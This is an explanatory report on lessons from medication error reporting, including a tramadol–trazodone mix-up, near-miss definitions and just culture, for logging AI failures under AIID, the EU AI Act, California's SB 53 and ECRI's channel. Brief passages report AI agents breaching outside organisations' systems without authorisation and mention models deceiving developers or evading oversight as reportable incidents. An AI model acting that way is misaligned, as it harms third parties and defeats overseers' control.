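# What medication error reporting systems teach about logging AI deployment failures

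## Medication error reporting and its basic terms

Medication error reporting means recording mistakes in prescribing, dispensing and giving medicines, and sending the records to people who can learn from them. Hospitals and pharmacies keep their own records, and many also send them to national bodies, which can see patterns that a single pharmacy would attribute to bad luck. The oldest American scheme began in 1975, and most of the others began in the 1990s and 2000s. Researchers and officials who want to log the failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now study these schemes as a precedent.

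### One error, from slip to report

Tramadol is an opioid painkiller. Trazodone is an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for poor sleep. The names look and sound alike, and ISMP's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the pair as an example of drug name confusion. (ISMP is the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit that works on preventing medication errors.)

Suppose a technician in a Canadian pharmacy is filling a prescription for tramadol. The technician types "tra" into the dispensing computer and picks trazodone from the list. The pharmacist who checks the bottle against the prescription may catch the mistake. If not, the patient may notice the wrong name on the label at the counter, or may take the tablets for a week and then call the pharmacy, drowsy and still in pain.

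Whoever notices, the staff then fill in a form. Ho, Hung and colleagues (2010), in *Community Pharmacy Incident Reporting*, describe the one that ISMP Canada, ISMP's sister organisation, built for community pharmacies. It has fourteen fields, and staff must complete seven of them:

- the date
- the type of error (here, the wrong drug)
- who discovered it
- the stage of the work at which it arose
- the drugs involved
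- the degree of harm to the patient
- a written account of what happened and how it came to light

The other seven are optional: the time of day, the patient's age and gender, contributing factors, any other details, what the pharmacy will change (with a person in charge and a target date), and a lesson for other pharmacies. Many answers are ticks or menu choices. Early users estimated that a report took about five minutes, but ISMP Canada had not yet run a formal evaluation.

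Staff must say what happened, but most of the space for explaining why is optional. ISMP Canada shortened the form from an older one for individual practitioners, which had a compulsory question on whether the drug's name, label or packaging was confusing. The pharmacy form has no such compulsory question, though that question matters most for tramadol and trazodone. A careful technician will mention the confusion in the written account, but a hurried one can submit a valid form that shows only that the wrong tablets went into the bottle. *To Err Is Human* (2000), the Institute of Medicine report that brought medical error to wide public attention in the United States, says the value of any error report lies in its narrative.

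The pharmacy's staff can search their reports and compare their totals with the national ones. ISMP Canada's analysts also read the reports and publish bulletins on what they find. According to a 2019 account by ISMP, the American organisation, a nurse or pharmacy technician there reads each report first, thanks the reporter by email, removes anything that identifies the patient or the workplace, and circulates the rest to all the professional staff, who comment on it and suggest questions for the reporter. ISMP also sends every report to the manufacturer and to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, and includes the reporter's contact details only with permission. A team then picks out the reports that deserve more work, giving most weight to whether anyone could take a specific action to prevent the next such error.

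Several such actions are possible for tramadol and trazodone. The pharmacy can move the two drugs to separate shelves the same afternoon. ISMP has urged the makers of electronic ordering systems and dispensing cabinets to require at least five letters in a drug search. The same rule in the pharmacy's software would probably have prevented this slip, because "tra" brings up both drugs and "trama" only one. Labels can also show the names as traMADol and traZODone, which ISMP Canada's *Definitions of Terms* lists as TALLman lettering. ISMP cannot require any of these changes. It sets no standards, and it says nobody funds it to read and investigate the reports.

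### Medication error, near miss, harm event

The usual definition of a medication error comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a council of American health organisations that first met in July 1995. Its *About Medication Errors* defines the term as a preventable event that "may cause or lead to inappropriate medication use or patient harm". The word "may" means that an event can count even if nobody took the wrong medication. The council includes prescribing, packaging and drug names among the sources of error, so two easily confused labels can count before anyone picks the wrong drug. *25 Years of Building Medication Safety* (Gallagher and Melnyk, 2020) records that the FDA adopted this definition. ISMP Canada defines a "medication incident" in nearly the same words.

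In March 1999, the council followed the definition with a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for sorting errors. Its eight headings are patient information, the event, the patient's outcome, the product, the personnel involved, the type of error, causes, and contributing factors. Hospitals can use it to design their own forms, and the Canadian pharmacy form is roughly a short version of the same list.

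A near miss is an error caught before it reaches the patient, such as when the pharmacist spots the trazodone at the final check. ISMP Canada uses a separate term, "no harm event", for an error that reaches the patient but causes no injury, as when the patient takes one wrong tablet and feels nothing. A harm event is an error that injures someone. ISMP Canada defines harm as any temporary or permanent impairment of body or mind, including pain, so a week of pain left untreated because of the trazodone would qualify.

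The Institute of Medicine used a broader definition of "near miss", covering any error that resulted in no harm, whether or not it reached a patient. The choice of definition greatly changes the share of errors counted as near misses. Elden and Ismail (2015), in *The Importance of Medication Errors Reporting*, sorted 1,467 errors from six months at a 177-bed Egyptian hospital. Staff stopped 695 before they reached a patient, 638 reached a patient without causing harm, and 21 caused harm. The other 113 were circumstances that could have led to an error. Near misses were 47% of the total if the term covers only errors stopped before reaching a patient, and 91% under the Institute of Medicine's definition.

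Clinical pharmacists were checking those wards daily, so the hospital probably found many errors that nobody would have reported. Near misses are scarcer in records that depend on staff choosing to report. *What is Near-Miss Reporting?*, from the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, gives figures from more than 5 million events that American healthcare providers reported to a body ECRI runs with ISMP, which it now owns. Only 15% were labelled "near miss" and two thirds had reached the patient, although ECRI says near misses are 10 to 100 times as common as events that actually happen. Staff may not bother to report an error they have already fixed, and they may also be unsure what counts as a near miss. *Close-call reporting systems may be underutilized in identifying potential medical errors* describes a test in which health professionals sorted written scenarios. Without a definition in front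 of them, they recognised errors 77.1% of the time but close calls, another name for near misses, only 62.9% of the time.

### Side effects belong in a different report

A patient who takes the right dose of the right drug and develops a rash has had an adverse drug reaction. Nobody made a mistake, and a report of the rash is evidence about the drug. A report of the tramadol mix-up is evidence about names, software and checking, and would be just as useful if both drugs were perfectly safe. ISMP therefore tells patients not to report side effects to it as errors and refers them to MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme.

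Some cases are hard to classify as errors or non-errors. Gallagher and Melnyk set out the terms that NCC MERP proposed in 2015. A severe allergic reaction to penicillin in a patient with no history of allergy is a "non-preventable adverse drug event". Harm from a normal dose of a drug that the prescriber should have known to avoid in that patient is "preventable", and so an error. The two patients might look identical in the emergency room. The cases differ in what the prescriber could have known, so a report that describes only the reaction will not show whether there was an error.

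AI failures often fall on the border between side effects and errors. A chatbot that invents a fact in ordinary use is more like a drug with a side effect than a technician who makes a mistake, and a record of the failure is evidence about the model. If a clinic passes the answer to a patient unchecked, the clinic has also made an error. One event can therefore call for two reports. The first would go to the developer, which built the model, and the second to the deployer, which put it to use.

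### Who must report, and who knows who reported

Reporting is mandatory when a legal or professional duty requires it, and voluntary when people choose whether to report. According to the Institute of Medicine, the two kinds of system have different purposes. Mandatory systems are meant to hold hospitals accountable. American states run most of them, focus on deaths and serious injuries, and can investigate and issue fines. Voluntary systems are meant for learning, so they focus on errors that did little or no harm and keep reports confidential. The Institute wanted both, under separate management. Wei and Heim (2025) reached a similar view in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine American industries. They found that few systems pursue both goals, because fear of fines deters the people whose reports are needed for learning.

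Some mandatory systems are not punitive, although the two terms are often paired. Nova Scotia has required its community pharmacies to report errors since 2010, and the reports, which include near misses, go to ISMP Canada for learning. A legal duty also doesn't guarantee reports. In the late 1990s New York's mandatory programme received about 20,000 reports a year, while Colorado's had received 17 in its first two years. The Institute of Medicine cited experts who consider all reporting effectively voluntary, since people can evade a mandate.

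In anonymous reporting nobody knows who sent the report, while in confidential reporting the collector knows but does not tell. Confidential reporting therefore allows follow-up questions. ISMP's staff can write back to ask what the screen looked like or how many prescriptions were waiting, but they cannot contact an anonymous reporter. The American aviation scheme on which many people model error reporting refuses anonymous reports. Its staff interview the reporter if they need to, and delete the name only afterward.

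Ho and colleagues describe a partly anonymous reporting system at ISMP Canada. They call it essentially anonymous, although the organisation as a whole holds both the reports and the pharmacies' identities. Each pharmacy signs a data-sharing agreement, and a single employee, who cannot see the reports, assigns it a username. The analysts who read the reports cannot tell which pharmacy sent them.

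Confidentiality also has legal limits. If US health workers report an error through a federally certified patient safety organisation, their analysis of why it happened is legally protected from use in a lawsuit. According to ECRI's *Report An Error*, this protection does not cover the basic facts of what happened or the patient's medical record.

### The main collectors

The American programme began as a column on medication errors in the journal *Hospital Pharmacy*. Cohen (2002), in *Prescription for Safety in Health Care*, recalls discussing the idea with a fellow pharmacist, Neil Davis, in late 1974. The first column, in March 1975, described an order for "4 U" of insulin that someone had read as 40 units. The rule was to print "what happened, never who did it". Cohen doubted that anyone would send in their own mistakes, but the column never ran short of material. The Institute of Medicine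 dates the reporting programme of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) from 1975, presumably because of the column, although Cohen founded ISMP only in 1994. The programme takes reports of actual and potential errors from health professionals, and ISMP has separate channels for vaccine errors and for consumers. The programme has always been small, and by the Institute of Medicine's count it received about 3,000 reports between 1993 and the end of that decade, mostly of new kinds of problem.

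The US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, started MEDMARX in August 1998 as an anonymous online reporting system for hospitals that paid a subscription. Hospital employees filed standard reports, and managers could compare their own hospital with unnamed others. According to *MedMARx report may aid in error prevention*, the system held 41,296 errors from 184 facilities for the year 2000, and 97% of the errors did no harm. BioSpace's *Quantros Acquires MEDMARX from United States Pharmacopeia* reported that the system held more than 1.5 million records, including adverse drug reactions, when a software company took it over.

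MedWatch, which the FDA launched in 1993, mainly collects reports of adverse reactions and faulty products. It also accepts reports of errors in the use of a product and mix-ups between similar names, according to Pharmacy Times' *From Blame to Data* (2026). Reporting is voluntary for doctors, pharmacists and patients, but manufacturers must report the adverse events they learn of. In the late 1990s, manufacturers submitted 90% of the roughly 235,000 drug reports the FDA received each year.

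In England, the National Patient Safety Agency set up the National Reporting and Learning System in 2003. It collected reports of all types of patient safety incidents in the National Health Service, including medication errors, largely through hospitals' own incident software. NHS England began replacing it with the Learn from Patient Safety Events service in 2021 and closed the old system in 2024.

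ISMP Canada was founded in 1999 and began accepting voluntary reports from practitioners the following year. In April 2010 it introduced a reporting form for community pharmacies, and those reports now go into a national repository. According to The Tablet's *A history of medication incident reporting in Canada* (2025), the repository has received more than 276,300 reports since 2010, as one province after another has made reporting mandatory.

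Japan's scheme covers only pharmacies. The Japan Council for Quality Health Care, a nonprofit foundation, has run it since 2008. The council calls it a near-miss project but uses the term broadly, so pharmacies also report errors that reached a patient and had little or no effect.

### Why people who log AI failures look here

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system in use caused harm or nearly did, and people trying to record such events face choices that pharmacists faced decades ago. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions of the term still differ on whether to count harm that never happened, and that AI has no widely adopted system for near misses like those in older high-risk industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses government-run "adverse event reporting" for AI, a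 term from medicine, and mentions MedWatch among the existing examples. But CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. In August 2026 ECRI began accepting reports of errors and near misses involving AI through its channel for faulty medical devices. In its survey of 124 people, mostly quality and safety managers, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether they had. Anyone building a log for such events can learn from pharmacists' experience what raised reporting, what produced fixes, and what went wrong.

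## How AI failures are recorded in 2026

A Canadian pharmacy that dispenses trazodone instead of tramadol reports the error to ISMP Canada. Someone who sees an AI system fail in December 2026 can report it to several places but usually has no duty to do so. Public databases collect news stories about AI failures, and a few laws require developers to report the most serious failures. Some companies voluntarily publish cases, and ECRI now collects cases from hospitals.

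Wei and Heim offer a framework for comparing arrangements like these. It describes a reporting system by seven choices:

- the goal, either learning or holding someone to account
- who submits reports and who receives them
- the kind of incident (safety, rights or security)
- how far the event got towards harm
- whether the law compels reporting
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what happens after the report arrives

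The Canadian pharmacy scheme has fairly settled answers to all seven, with learning as its goal.

On the fourth choice, Wei and Heim distinguish four stages: hazard, situation, near miss and harm event. The tramadol mix-up fits them well. Two similar names in one drop-down list are a hazard, which becomes a situation when a technician types "tra". ISMP Canada receives reports of near misses and harm events, and sometimes of the earlier stages. Under most AI laws, reporting begins only at the harm event, and the public databases depend on journalists, who seldom write about an error that somebody caught in time.

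### From news story to database entry

The best-known collection of AI failures is the AI Incident Database (AIID). In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, McGregor (2026), recalls starting the work in late 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes and nobody kept a shared record of them. McGregor used aviation, which had such records, as the model.

One of McGregor's examples is a traffic camera that read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate. British news outlets reported in October 2021 that a driver in Surrey had received a fine for using a bus lane in Bath. A woman had walked past the camera there in a shirt with the word "KNITTER" on it, and the driver's plate was KN19 TER.

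A reader submits the link to such an article through AIID's public form, and the submission joins a queue. An editor checks it against AIID's definition of an incident, an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, the editor doesn't have to prove it. If AIID already has the event, the editor adds the article to the existing entry. Otherwise the editor creates a new one with a date, a short description, and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and victims. AIID also keeps a leaderboard of submitters to attract more reports, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

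In the shirt case, the deployer is the local council, the victim is the driver, and the developer is the company that made the plate-reading software. A newspaper has little reason to find out which company that was.

The same article can enter other collections. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for AI incidents and classifies them. AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI and algorithmic "incidents and controversies", takes submissions from the public, as AIID does. MIT's incident tracker takes its reports from AIID and uses a language model to label each one by cause, type of risk and severity. Anyone who added up the four collections could therefore count the same incident four times. The collections also define incidents differently. The OECD requires actual harm, while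 AIID and AIAAIC also accept events that could have caused harm. AIAAIC's definition covers only events that become public, and the other collections have the same limit in practice.

Nobody along this route has questioned the council or looked at the camera's logs. The entry is therefore unlikely to show the software's confidence in its reading, whether an employee looked at the photograph before the fine went out, or how many other drivers were wrongly fined. ISMP's staff can send questions to the person who reported an error, but an AIID editor can usually only look for a better newspaper article. Wei and Heim concluded that the independent databases often lack the information people need to prevent a repeat. They also observed that most of AIID's top contributors came from civil society, so the companies that hold the logs were mostly absent.

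### What the databases contain

MIT's charts show roughly what AIID contains, in percentages rather than totals. A language model assigned the labels, and MIT rates its agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two human experts.

About half of the incidents in AIID are intentional. The largest category of risk is malicious use, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Medication error reporting deals with almost no intentional harm. A technician who picks the wrong drug can explain how it happened and does not want it to happen again, but a fraudster has no such wish and will not file a report even if promised confidentiality. The pharmacy precedent therefore applies to only roughly half of AIID's incidents, those in which a system failed someone who was trying to use it properly.

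Only 2% of the incidents happened before the system's release. Faults that companies catch in testing must be far more common than that, but they rarely enter AIID because newspapers seldom report them. These faults are the nearest AI parallel to the wrong bottle that a pharmacist stops at the final check.

For the same reason, the number of entries doesn't reliably show how many failures occurred, just as Colorado's 17 reports in two years didn't reliably show how many errors its hospitals made. The count could rise because AI systems failed more often, or only because journalists took more interest. MIT advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative, since reporting is voluntary and reports vary greatly in detail.

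### The shared system that never formed

McGregor intended companies and governments to collect and share incidents alongside AIID. In June 2026, McGregor wrote that after eight years this had not happened "in the way we hoped".

Companies are in the best position to explain their own failures, but McGregor argues that they fear creating evidence for lawsuits. Many collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without labelling them as harm.

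Government officials have shared information about security flaws for decades through public catalogues of software vulnerabilities, and companies largely accept this because everyone gains when a flaw is patched. But powerful companies have reason to fight a public register of harms, which could increase their legal liabilities. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and widen the scope once they have the staff and are used to the work. The advice to companies is to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements.

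Both suggestions look practical, but both would leave gaps that a pharmacist would notice. A company that follows the second has a good internal log but no equivalent of ISMP Canada to share its lessons with others. Its engineers learn from the failure, while a competitor with much the same model has to wait for a failure of its own. A security register would miss the driver in Surrey and the clinic that passes on a chatbot's invented answer, because nobody attacked anything in either case. Widening the register later may also be hard, since McGregor acknowledges that security methods fit other kinds of incident badly and that forcing them together slows adoption.

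### The European duty to report

The most detailed legal duty to report AI failures is in Article 73 of the EU AI Act. The "provider" (roughly the developer) of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used in hiring or policing, must report any "serious incident", but not near misses, to the authorities of the country where it happened. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

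The deadlines depend on the event:

- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

These are the latest deadlines allowed, and the report is due sooner if the provider has already established that its system was probably the cause. The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A pharmacy, by contrast, can move its look-alike bottles to separate shelves the same afternoon. The authority has seven days from the notification to take its own measures, which can include a recall.

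Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. But amendments the EU published nine days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, Article 73 has very little to apply to. Systems already on sale when the rules start will stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. European reports will therefore probably not surge in early 2028.

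If an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries are reported under the separate rules for medical devices. A European counterpart to the tramadol report would therefore be recorded separately from other AI failures.

The system for receiving reports is also unfinished. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written in late July 2026, the European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025 but had not finalized it. By then, only five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had fully notified the Commission of their contact points.

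Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 and stated that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office will also receive the Article 73 reports when a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so much of the chatbot industry would report to a single regulator.

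For those products the AI Office has powers that ISMP has never had. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU and copy its records. The office can order changes and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It must publish its decisions with the company's name and any fine. Article 73 does not require the incident reports themselves to be published, though national authorities must forward them to the Commission. The 1975 pharmacy column did nearly the opposite, printing what happened but never who did it. In Wei and Heim's terms, the EU has built a system for accountability, and companies will know this when they decide how frankly to describe a failure.

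Even after the postponed rules take effect, most of the events now in AIID would fall outside Article 73. MIT's classifier labels 26% of them as high-risk under the Act and another 5% as prohibited uses.

### California, New York and Congress

Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California followed with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

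Sidhu and colleagues list the four events that qualify. Three involve actual harm:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It counts even if nobody is harmed, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Few pharmacists would call this a near miss, but it is the closest the law comes to covering one, and the law as a whole is comparable to a rule requiring pharmacies to report only deaths and sabotage.

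The law provides for an anonymised, aggregated annual summary starting in January 2027, so no totals are due yet. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, so the summary may show whether outsiders notice things that developers do not. Much of the system is still being developed. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) treats California's choices in implementing the law as likely to influence rules elsewhere. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced further steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

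New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. It borrows California's definition but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*. An earlier version would have required reports only for events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars in damage. The final text is broader, but still far from covering the everyday errors that fill ISMP Canada's repository.

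Two bills in Congress take opposite approaches. One is H.R. 9333, the U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which Representative Deborah Ross introduced on 18 June with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, set up a voluntary programme. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes the programme as covering vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, with common definitions and a national database. Of all the American proposals, it is the most like a medication error scheme, because it is voluntary and would accept reports of flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. It also fits McGregor's advice to start from security, since NIST would consult the government's cybersecurity agency.

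Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would instead require companies to notify the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents. One example is a model attempting to evade human oversight, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS. The department would have to tell Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. Neither bill would require companies to report ordinary failures, because Moran's covers only certain dangerous incidents and Ross's does not require any reports.

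### What developers publish

Some accounts of AI failures come from the companies whose models failed. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report on two incidents from the summer of 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of outside organisations. The Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three of them. Both companies disclosed documents voluntarily.

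In the OpenAI incident in July, the company whose systems were breached could describe the damage, but only OpenAI could explain the cause. On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had been running in an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI could also decide how much of the cause to publish. METR, an outside evaluator, published its own investigation in August, which gave readers a second account to compare with OpenAI's.

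OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the EU AI Act required the report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the event reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Under California's definition, the breach probably would not count because it injured nobody. Less prominent cases will be easy to leave out if lawyers cannot agree on whether the year's most widely discussed AI incident was reportable.

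Voluntary disclosure did not satisfy the regulator either. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny, the office had judged the documents from both companies insufficient. Uuk (2026) records in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by mid-November the AI Office was presenting a review of technological developments, including incidents, to the forum that advises on the Act.

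Developers have an advantage over pharmacies because they can search their own records for failures. A pharmacy's log includes a wrong tablet only if someone notices the error and is willing to write it down. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen each exchange as it happens, slower classifiers that re-examine suspicious exchanges, and periodic reviews of stored logs. In principle, this monitoring could produce a steady supply of recorded near misses without anyone having to admit a mistake.

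Automated monitoring would not catch everything. In one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in cloud services that run generative AI. The developer's logs would also miss harm that happens after the user closes the window, such as when a patient acts on bad advice. And the company would still decide whether to report a near miss to anyone outside. Pharmacies mostly have to overcome the reluctance of individual staff to report, while AI developers also have to overcome that of their legal departments.

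### Reports from hospitals

ECRI, which also works on medication error reporting, runs the AI reporting channel most like a medication error scheme. Its Problem Reporting Network has taken reports of faulty medical devices and technology since 1972, and *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) covered its extension to AI in August 2026. Reporting is free and confidential, and errors that staff caught before they reached a patient qualify. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If the fault could affect other hospitals, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

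The promised reply to the sender is notable because none of the AI laws above guarantees one. The difficulty is getting the report written in the first place. Of the 124 respondents to ECRI's survey, all of whom work on safety, 9% (about 11 people) knew of an AI error that had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. Many more could not tell whether they had seen a wrong output at all. The respondents most often encountered ambient scribes, which draft the doctor's notes from the audio of a consultation. A scribe's most common error may be an omission, which is hard to spot in a tidy note.

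Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes two American health systems' efforts to record AI involvement in the error reports that staff already file. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its safety reporting system so that staff can mark when an algorithm was involved. Reviewers who understand AI then help find the cause, and a separate inbox takes problems that are not about safety. MedStar Health has a similar option, which its human factors director, Raj Ratwani, called "a weak solution" because staff may blame the error on something else and never tick the box.

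Ratwani also cited simulations in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it. People cannot report errors they miss, and this is a bigger problem with AI than with tablets. A patient given trazodone instead of tramadol can notice the name on the label or the pain that does not go away, but a patient whose doctor approved a wrong but plausible message may have no such clue. Nicoleta Economou, who leads Duke's AI oversight, added that one faulty system can repeat the same mistake across many patients before anyone connects the cases. This supports having a national collector, since the connection may be visible only to someone who reads reports from many hospitals.

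### The AI channels beside a pharmacy scheme

The table compares these channels with ISMP Canada's scheme for community pharmacies. The columns on reporters, near misses and later action come from Wei and Heim's framework, but the column on who can see the cause does not. Pharmacy staff who report an error can usually also explain it, so people designing the forms did not have to ask who could see the cause. With AI, the person who sees the failure often has no contact with anyone at the company that can explain it.

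| Channel | Who reports | Do near misses count? | Who can see the cause | Who analyses | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISMP Canada's pharmacy scheme | Pharmacy staff | Yes | Mostly the staff who report | The pharmacy and ISMP Canada | The pharmacy, for its own work; ISMP Canada can only advise |
| Public AI databases | Anyone, mostly from news stories | Yes at AIID and AIAAIC; no at the OECD | Usually only the developer or deployer | Editors, researchers and automated classifiers | Nobody |
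| EU Article 73 (little effect before December 2027) | The provider | No | The provider, and the authority if it investigates | The provider, with the authority's oversight | The national authority, or the AI Office for some products |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models; the public may also report | Only if a model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk | The developer | The developer; the state publishes annual summaries from 2027 | The developer; the reporting duty adds no power to order a fix |
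| Developers' own disclosures | The developer | If the developer chooses | The developer | The developer, occasionally an outside evaluator | The developer |
| ECRI's network | Clinicians and healthcare organisations | Yes | Often only the developer; staff may not know that AI was involved | ECRI's engineers and clinicians | The hospital, manufacturer or regulator; ECRI can only advise |

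## Theories of why people report errors or stay silent

ECRI's channel for AI errors, like ISMP Canada's for pharmacies, depends on people choosing to report errors that may embarrass them. Theories about that choice begin with the causes of errors, because someone who expects to be blamed has a reason to hide an error.

### Slips at the front line and the weaknesses behind them

The most influential account, the psychologist James Reason's *Human error* (2000), contrasts two ways of explaining a mistake. The person approach attributes it to carelessness or forgetfulness in whoever made it, and the response is discipline, retraining or posters. The system approach assumes that good staff will go on making errors, and attributes the mistake to defences that failed to stop it.

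Reason calls the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient "active failures". He calls the underlying weaknesses "latent conditions". Designers, managers and writers of procedures built these in earlier, sometimes through decisions that were sensible at the time. Some latent conditions, such as understaffing, make errors more likely, while others, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, weaken the defences against them. In the tramadol mix-up, the active failure is the technician's click on trazodone. The latent conditions include two similar names, software that accepts a three-letter search, and perhaps a rota that leaves one tired pharmacist to check every bottle.

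James Reason compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. The pharmacist's final check is one slice, and the patient's glance at the label is another. Harm usually requires the holes in several slices to line up, so a near miss shows which defences failed and which one stopped the error.

Reason also argues that errors recur in patterns, because the same circumstances lead different people to make similar mistakes. If so, dismissing the technician doesn't fix the drop-down list, and the next technician could make the same error. The most useful part of a report is then its description of the circumstances. Managers can also find and fix latent conditions before anyone is hurt, but the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

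Many of the latent conditions behind AI failures are inside the developer's organization, where the staff who report failures can't see them. Frontline reports will therefore reveal less about causes than they do in a pharmacy, however willing staff are to report.

### Just culture

People report errors when they trust the organisation, and in Reason's view that trust requires a shared understanding of which acts still deserve blame. This is the idea behind a just culture. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety, turned it into guidance for hospitals. He wrote *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001) for the managers of hospitals that were about to adopt a reporting scheme for blood transfusion errors.

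Marx criticized disciplining staff according to the outcomes of their errors. Parkland Hospital in Dallas had until recently given nurses points for each medication error, and a nurse with more than 55 points could lose the job. The outcome added 5 points if the error did no harm and 70 if the patient died. Marx estimated that an intoxicated nurse whose patient escaped harm might score between 10 and 20, while a well-meaning nurse whose patient died would score in the 80s or 90s.

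Punishing every deliberate breach of a rule creates a different problem by discouraging reports of unsafe habits. One US airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, and most of these violations were habits that the workforce had drifted into without seeing the danger. Mechanics who expected punishment for each breach would leave it out of their reports, and the airline would never learn about the habit.

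Marx therefore wanted employers to judge the risk a person knowingly took. The 2001 guide had four overlapping categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation. By 2007, when the US government patient safety site PSNet published the interview *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, there were three. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key* explains how to respond to each.

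| Behaviour | What it means | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | An unintended slip, lapse or mistake | Transposing two digits of a dose | Console the person and redesign the system |
| At-risk behaviour | A choice whose risk the person does not see, or wrongly thinks is small or justified | An experienced pharmacist rushing past drug interaction warnings | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
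| Reckless behaviour | Conscious disregard of a risk the person knows to be substantial and unjustifiable | Operating on a patient while drunk | Discipline |

The table does not include the degree of harm. Coaching here means a conversation about a risk the person had stopped noticing, and ECRI distinguishes it from "counselling", which is often the first step towards dismissal. ECRI regards at-risk behaviour as the largest safety problem of the three, partly because workplaces reward it. For example, a pharmacist gets thanked for sending up a missing dose quickly without stopping to ask why it went missing, which would keep a nurse waiting.

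Marx quotes a commentary on American criminal law that defends punishing carelessness because the threat of punishment gives people an extra motive to pay attention. Marx thought employers gained more from hearing about errors than from punishing them, and cited drops in accidents in aviation and industry. But those fields changed many things at once, so the drops are weak evidence about the effect of discipline alone.

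### One dispensing error, step by step

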